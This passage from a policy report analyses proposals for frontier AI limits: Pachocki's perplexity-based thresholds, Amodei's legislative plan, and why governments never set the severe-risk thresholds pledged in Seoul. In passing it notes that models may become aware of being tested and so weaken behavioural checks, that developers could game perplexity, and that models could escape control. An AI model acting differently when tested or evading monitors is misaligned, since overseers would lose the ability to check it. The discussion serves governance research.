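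### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Thresholds like OpenAI's apply only to the company that sets them, so a competitor can set a higher one. To address this, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that all developers should measure their models with the same metric, perplexity, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines the year before.

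A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose the text has N tokens, and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens that actually appeared. Its log-perplexity is then:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

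Perplexity is e raised to the power L. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options. A lower score means better predictions.

OpenAI had never published these scores for its models before. The table gives the main scores listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns are conversions that assume natural logarithms.

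| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small improvements in the score have accompanied large gains in ability. Models first became fluent in conversation, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced results on open problems in mathematics, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

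Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could provide early warning of them even when nobody knows what to test for. He says he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he expects models in that range to be more aware of being tested and today's main methods of checking their behaviour to work less well. He also thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

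His remedy is an industry standard under which developers commit not to cross a development limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they reach a concrete research milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers would set another limit and another milestone.

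Under Pachocki's plan, developers would stop at a certain level of general ability, even if no one had found a specific danger, because they could no longer be confident that they understood the model. A company safety framework instead calls for particular safeguards when a model has a dangerous ability.

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a start date. He gave the range from 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast of where new abilities will appear, not as a proposed limit. Altman backed the essay at once, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, but OpenAI has not promised to stop at any particular score.

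### Comparing scores between companies

The main objection to common limits is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get lower scores per token and appear closer to any fixed limit than they are.

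Invented numbers make the problem clear. Model A scores 0.80 per token and uses 0.25 tokens per character of text. Model B scores 0.70 per token and uses 0.30. To compare them fairly, multiply the two figures for each model:

- Model A: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.200 per character
- Model B: 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 per character

Model B looks stronger than model A per token but is weaker per character. If developers had agreed to stop at 0.75 per token, B's developer would have to stop while A's could continue, even though A is the better model.

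Even a small difference in how text is divided into tokens matters, because the range Pachocki singles out is so narrow. Suppose B's developer used 3% more tokens for the same text, 0.309 per character instead of 0.300, and the model predicted the text exactly as well as before. Its score per token would fall from 0.70 to 0.68, from one end of the range to the other, although the model would be no more capable.

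Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, since developers can report scores per character. Davidmanheim's complaint is partly about good faith. He thinks a company that wants a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and other companies do not have that code. A common limit would need a shared text that no developer had used in training. Someone would have to keep that text secret and run every company's models on it. A model trained mostly on software would also do better on code than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose.

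### Whether perplexity measures the right thing

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity can favour a less accurate one, because perplexity heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 60%, for a log-perplexity of 0.59. The second is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9%, for a worse score of 0.69. A limit on perplexity would therefore work best alongside direct tests of what a model can do, which Pachocki's "other measurements" could include.

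Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, also objects that a developer could deliberately worsen a model's score while barely harming the abilities it cares about. He adds that the score covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that can add a great deal of ability. Pachocki himself notes that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity, though it often makes the model much more useful. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies use. He also doubts that anyone will soon be able to show that exceeding a limit is safe, so the first limit might become permanent or collapse.

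Davidmanheim answered that perplexity is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives unless a developer sabotages it, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough. Compute caps, like compute thresholds, would become less effective as algorithms improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better guide than compute alone for this reason. Mowshowitz himself calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. That seems right, because developers could use perplexity to tell that a model is likely to have new abilities, but they would still have to find out what those abilities were.

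### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei had called for slower development in September. In that essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. In November he turned to law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements for a bill covering frontier developers:

- mandatory risk assessments
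- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies, with access like that of employees
- speed limits, to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human control
- measures to pace frontier development as a whole

The government would be able to block training it considered too risky. A developer with a model much stronger than its predecessor would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic has started following some of the principles voluntarily and working with embedded evaluators.

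The plan goes further than Anthropic's earlier support for state laws that require developers to describe their safety practices. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that transparency was "no longer sufficient" and that governments needed a more substantial role.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. According to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are meant to control, for example by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic had faced this accusation before over its support for regulation.

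The charge has some merit. Anthropic already does part of what the law would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing, and its staff would have an advantage in any discussion of how the rules should work. But the strictest parts would apply to the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Anthropic would also be giving the government power to block its work only months after the same government forced it to withdraw two products. Whether the rules would reduce the risk is a separate question. Congress could address much of the charge by letting independent specialists write the definitions and by exempting developers far from the frontier.

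### What governments would have to define

Pachocki's proposal gives governments almost no role. He addressed it to developers, who would choose the measure, the first limit and the milestone for going beyond it. In the opinion article *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, engineering professor Fauchet (2026) supports the idea but wants companies to take their agreement to governments in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and elsewhere. He asks who would monitor compliance and expects any standard to need revising within a year or two.

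If governments took up the proposal, the arithmetic would be easier than the other tasks. They would have to choose the text, find a trusted body to hold it, get access to models before release, and decide when a new monitoring tool was good enough to lift the limit. A company that has spent billions of dollars on its next model has an interest in judging the tool good enough.

Amodei would give governments much more to do, but his outline contains no threshold for severe risk. Congress or a regulator would have to decide which findings in a risk assessment justify blocking a training run. They would also have to define a "much stronger" model for the waiting period. Otherwise a company could release a series of small improvements, none large enough to require a wait, and have a far more capable model by the end of the year.

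A law that let the government block training without defining when to use that power would leave developers in much the same position as in June 2026, although the government would have a clearer legal basis for its decisions. Even a rough definition would help, and legislators could start with De Mooy's recommendation to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the detailed tests secret.

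## Why governments did not agree thresholds

No signatory government has publicly explained why governments did not agree the thresholds pledged in Seoul. Researchers and commentators suggest five possible reasons: nobody was in charge of the work, political priorities changed in 2025, nobody could measure the risks well enough, companies knew more than governments and had already written thresholds, and states feared falling behind rivals.

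The lack of anyone in charge best explains why governments had no proposals by February 2025. The other explanations better account for why they still have not agreed on thresholds.

### Nobody in charge

The ministers did not assign anyone to define the thresholds. Britain came closest to accepting the task. In the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said countries would work together to set thresholds and that Britain would "continue to play the leading role" in advancing the discussion. But this was one minister's remark, and her government left office that July.

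Before the Paris summit, the think tank CFG was still suggesting that the summit coordinate work on thresholds and that an organisation such as the OECD might chair it. Governments had therefore probably not chosen a chair by then.

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit where ministers made the plan, but the deadline fell under France, and no office was responsible for carrying the work from one host to the next. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo informed by a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, recommended a small semi-permanent secretariat. They also recommended technical and ministerial meetings between summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments. In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, still found informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an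 ad hoc secretariat. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* adds that the series has no formal way of monitoring what participants do.

There is evidence against this explanation too. In the 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues list the ability to meet regularly without a formal framework as a strength of the early summits, and credit the series with several successes. The lack of legal force is an even weaker explanation, because all the other Seoul pledges were also voluntary, and governments and companies still carried out some of them.

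### What happened to the other Seoul pledges

Four pledges from Seoul allow a rough test of whether a named owner made the difference.

| Pledge | Who was responsible | What existed in May 2024 | Result by the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the scientific report on AI safety | Yoshua Bengio as chair, with the British institute as host | An interim report | Published in time |
| Cooperate through AI safety institutes | The institutes, in a network launched by the US commerce secretary | Several institutes and some bilateral agreements | A joint statement in November 2024 |
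| Publish company safety frameworks | Each company | Three companies' frameworks | At least four signatories published in time |
| Develop proposals for severe-risk thresholds | Nobody | Company capability thresholds, and EU and US compute thresholds | No known proposals |

The scientific report had the clearest arrangements. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) describes hosting Bengio's expert writing group as one of the British institute's first activities. The report also had a head start, because governments had commissioned it after the Bletchley summit.

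The institutes' network is a better comparison, because it began with a text as vague as the threshold plan. In the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders affirmed the importance of coordination. But as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out, they set no specific goals and only listed kinds of cooperation that the work "may include". Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, still launched the network in Seoul. In September she and the secretary of state announced its members and a first meeting in San Francisco in November. The vague wording evidently did not prevent progress once a senior official and existing institutes had taken up the work.

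But the projects that had owners were also easier. Governments can publish a scientific report or send experts to a meeting without stating how much risk they will accept. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of having an owner from the effect of having a simpler task.

The companies' frameworks help a little in explaining why governments did not agree thresholds, because the companies also had to write thresholds by the same deadline and with the same poor science. Each company was responsible for its own framework, and several of the leading developers produced one. Six of the original 16 companies still had not done so by December 2025, so clear responsibility did not guarantee results. A company could also decide alone, whereas any common government proposal needed support from other governments.

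Two later cases also suggest that making someone responsible gets a document written but does not make governments agree on a public limit. The EU AI Act made the AI Office responsible for a code of practice, which CSIS says was due by 2 May 2025. The code appeared ten weeks late, and it leaves companies to set the thresholds. President Trump's June 2026 order named an official to set the American cyber threshold, and the White House said it had finished the wider framework on time, but that framework is secret.

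### The change of priorities

Critics of the Paris summit mostly blame politics. Transformer argues that "national self-interest" derailed serious work on governance, and that President Macron turned the meeting into a showcase for French technology companies. In a RUSI commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet call the summit a setback for managing AI risk.

The companies' safety frameworks and the scientific report were ready on time but were discussed on the margins of the summit, which supports this view. If governments had brought a draft on thresholds, it would probably have fared no better.

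The change of government in Washington was probably not the main cause, because it came only three weeks before the deadline. If signatories had been working seriously on thresholds through 2024, they would probably have left some trace, such as a drafting group or an early outline. Outsiders also still seemed to think progress was possible in January 2025. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, listed continued progress on safety commitments as one of three outcomes on which the summit's success depended.

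The explanation that France had other priorities fits the dates better, since French officials had already said in 2024 that safety would be one topic among five. But the other 26 countries and the EU could still have drafted thresholds themselves.

Politics does more to explain why nobody revived the plan afterwards, though it does not explain it fully. By the time of the leaders' September call and the Paris Call in 2026, many governments were again interested in severe risks, but they still did not define thresholds for them.

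### Why the risk is hard to measure

Koessler and colleagues (2024) describe the appeal of risk thresholds, which set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, and the main obstacle to using them.

Risk thresholds are appealing because they deal with the harm itself. A regulator can express different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and hold them to the same standard. With capability thresholds alone, a company might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Capability thresholds also tend to reflect whether a model could contribute to a disaster, not how likely it is to do so, so they can be too strict if, for instance, the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it. Setting a risk limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

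The main obstacle is estimating the risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning parts of the problem, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, to different assessors.

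While estimates remain so unreliable, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, and no risk threshold to settle a decision by itself.

### An estimate on both sides of the limit

An example with invented figures shows how large the uncertainty can be. Suppose a government decides that a model must not create more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. It assumes that would-be attackers lack one essential step, which the model might supply. Experts then give a plausible range for each part of the calculation:

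| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the model supplies the missing step | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of an attack (the three multiplied) | 5 in a million | 1 in 100 |

The estimates range from one-twentieth of the limit to 100 times the limit, so two careful assessors could use figures within the experts' ranges and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

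Better tests of the model would still leave the yearly risk very uncertain. Even if they established that the model had exactly a 3% chance of supplying the missing step, the yearly risk could be anywhere between 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 1,000, because the tests do not measure how many people will attempt an attack or how often they would succeed.

The same problem arises if the government works backwards from its limit to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. To find the highest acceptable chance that the model supplies the missing step, it divides the limit by the other two quantities:

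- With the high estimates: 0.0001 ÷ (1 × 0.10) = 0.1%
- With the low estimates: 0.0001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 10%

A capability threshold anywhere between 0.1% and 10% would be consistent with the same risk limit. Someone would have to choose a figure within that hundredfold range, and there was not yet enough scientific evidence to settle the choice.

### What recent risk modelling adds

By 2026 researchers had better tools for this kind of calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two of them.

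One method, from Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and colleagues, divides an attack into steps. Assessors estimate the existing risk from historical data, then ask experts how much an AI model would improve an attacker's chances at each step. A computer draws thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges and counts how often each result occurs. In the example above, this would show how likely the extremes of 5 in a million and 1 in 100 were.

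The result depends on whether the quantities vary independently. If they do, all three will rarely be high at once. But a model that can supply a missing step is probably also good at helping with the rest of the attack, so high values may well occur together. Most current risk models assume independence, and correcting this takes a lot of information because the number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five quantities to 45 with ten.

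*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using Bayesian networks, which can represent such relationships. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. Assessors can update it when they get new test results or reports of attacks, and can include defences as well as threats. However, large networks need very many probabilities, and where data are scarce, experts have to estimate them.

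Neither method solves the problem of validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. The workshop's participants also warned that a risk model usually covers only some of the ways harm could occur. Its result may therefore be a minimum estimate of the risk, whereas a government setting a safety limit needs to know how high the risk might be.

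The methods are already more useful for other decisions, such as choosing safeguards, because two risk models may disagree about the expected damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. Researchers can also check parts of a risk model with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novices. But two years after Seoul, specialists still could not reliably tell a government whether a frontier model exceeded a numerical risk limit.

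### Whether ministers needed better measurements

Measurement was probably not the decisive obstacle, because companies wrote thresholds using descriptions of capabilities and the judgement of their staff. The Seoul ministers could have done the same, since they had never promised to express thresholds as probabilities.

Several researchers, including CFG and the Berkeley group that proposed a figure of 25 percentage points, have argued for this kind of interim threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* likewise recommends a pragmatic approach "in the absence of a perfect method", combining tests of the model with studies of attackers and the likely damage. Nuclear safety and terrorism research already use expert judgement. It works best in structured sessions with an experienced facilitator, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and experts who understand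 both AI and a given danger are scarce.

Expert judgement would not have removed the uncertainty in the example. A panel that set the capability threshold at 1% would have been choosing from a range of 0.1% to 10%. But companies make the same choice whenever they release a model, usually without stating it. Governments could have published a provisional figure and changed it as the evidence improved.

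Regulators do revise such limits. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three replaced them, which simplified licensing and left the total allowed risk about the same.

Poor measurement is therefore a good explanation for why governments have not agreed risk thresholds in the narrow sense. It is a weak explanation for why they have not agreed capability thresholds, and a weaker one for why they have not produced a draft. Governments are not known to have tried to set a threshold and given up because the estimates were too uncertain.

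### How nuclear power and aviation got their limits

Other industries took decades to set numerical limits. In nuclear power, governments began by sharing technical knowledge, most prominently at a conference in Geneva in 1955. RUSI credits these early conferences with creating an international forum on nuclear governance during the Cold War.

The US Reactor Safety Study followed in 1975. It was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Its analysts worked backwards from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also worked forwards from a single fault, such as a loss of coolant, through the ways safety systems might succeed or fail.

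American nuclear regulators consulted the public on safety goals and had set them out by 1983, eight years after the first full estimate of the risk and 28 years after the Geneva conference. To judge how much risk was acceptable, they compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. They considered the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. The ministers in Seoul had given themselves less than nine months to define thresholds for AI.

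British nuclear regulation uses two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The AI thresholds have a similar structure, with the ministers' point for requiring safeguards below the companies' point for stopping.

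Aviation had good statistics and an excellent safety record. Its data were so much better than other industries' that maritime regulators used them to work out how much benefit should justify a given risk of death. Most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied limits from elsewhere, which is probably why so many cap an individual's risk of death at the same level, one in a million per year.

AI in 2024 lacked most of these conditions. The experts in Palaiseau mentioned two of the gaps, the shortage of accident data and the difficulty of foreseeing what a general-purpose model might do. There were two more:

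- **A comparison.** Nuclear regulators could ask whether their industry was as safe as coal. No existing industry offers the same range of benefits as AI, so it is unclear what the comparison should be.
- **A regulator.** Nuclear operators hold licences, and a regulator can impose new requirements on them. In 2024 no authority had that kind of control over the release of frontier models in the United States or Britain.

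The shortage of data is a smaller obstacle to setting thresholds than it appears. The Reactor Safety Study broke a kind of accident with few precedents into smaller failures whose likelihood analysts could estimate, and AI researchers now try to do the same.

Older industries have not fully agreed on thresholds either. The acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Regulators in each country could set a number and act on it without waiting for the rest of the world. The Seoul signatories could have begun the same way, by setting national thresholds that others might copy.

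### The companies' head start

Some researchers trace the weakness of AI governance to the power of companies. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that companies have far better information, resources and technical skills than those who would regulate them. Just Security's *The tragedy of AI governance* lists three obstacles: the shift of power from public to private hands, states' fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and the failings of global institutions.

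Government AI agencies have far less money than the companies they deal with. In a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues contrast the £100 million that Britain committed to its AI institute over two years with an industry forecast that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. Agencies also struggle to hire enough technical staff, and they often cannot run their own tests on the strongest models without the developer's cooperation.

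British ministers may also have felt less need for thresholds of their own because they already had promises from the main developers. When they answered later questions about Seoul, they spoke of the companies' commitments and the institute's tests.

It is plausible that company thresholds made the government ones seem unnecessary, but this is hard to prove because the ministers announced their own plan the day after the companies' pledge, and no official is known to have said so afterwards.

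The knowledge gap is also a poor reason for having no proposals. Officials could have started from the thresholds that companies had already published and added what they knew about attackers and national defences. Most importantly, they did not need access to a model's weights to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Rivalry between states

Rivalry between the United States and China is the broadest explanation, and a Chatham House paper makes the fullest case for it. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would expose its developers' confidential models. Both are investing heavily in the hope of a lasting advantage. For 2025, the paper puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and projected Chinese investment at $98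 billion.

Other countries worry about being left behind. According to Chatham House, the EU has shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness, the British government has pursued American investment instead of the AI regulation it had promised, and France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the AI Act's rules on the models that underlie many AI products. Britain, France, Germany and the EU had all signed the Seoul statement.

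This is good evidence that governments are reluctant to accept burdensome limits. But the ministers at Seoul wanted only proposals, with no inspections or binding restrictions, and China did not sign. The United States signed in May 2024, when competition with China was already intense.

Rivalry is also a weaker explanation given the dangers that ministers named. No government gains an advantage over its rivals when a terrorist group acquires a pathogen or a model escapes its developer's control. Chatham House argues that rivals cannot trust each other to restrain their military capabilities, which would apply to cyberattacks by states, but the ministers had left those out. A government might still fear that safeguards against the named dangers would slow its companies down, but it could have weighed that concern after seeing a proposal.

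Rivalry better explains the years after Paris, particularly the lack of common limits that include both the United States and China. The two countries still attend the same meetings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 UN member states took part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and that a second session will follow in New York in May 2027. When the US government wanted a threshold that summer, it began making its own and kept the details secret. Chatham House had given readers reason to expect something similar in March.

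Chatham House thinks lasting international rules may come only after a crisis, once inaction does politicians more harm than coordination. One example it gives of such a crisis is a failure that reveals how little control people have over a model. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were failures of this kind, though on a small scale. World leaders and UN officials called for international limits in the following months, but none proposed a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous.
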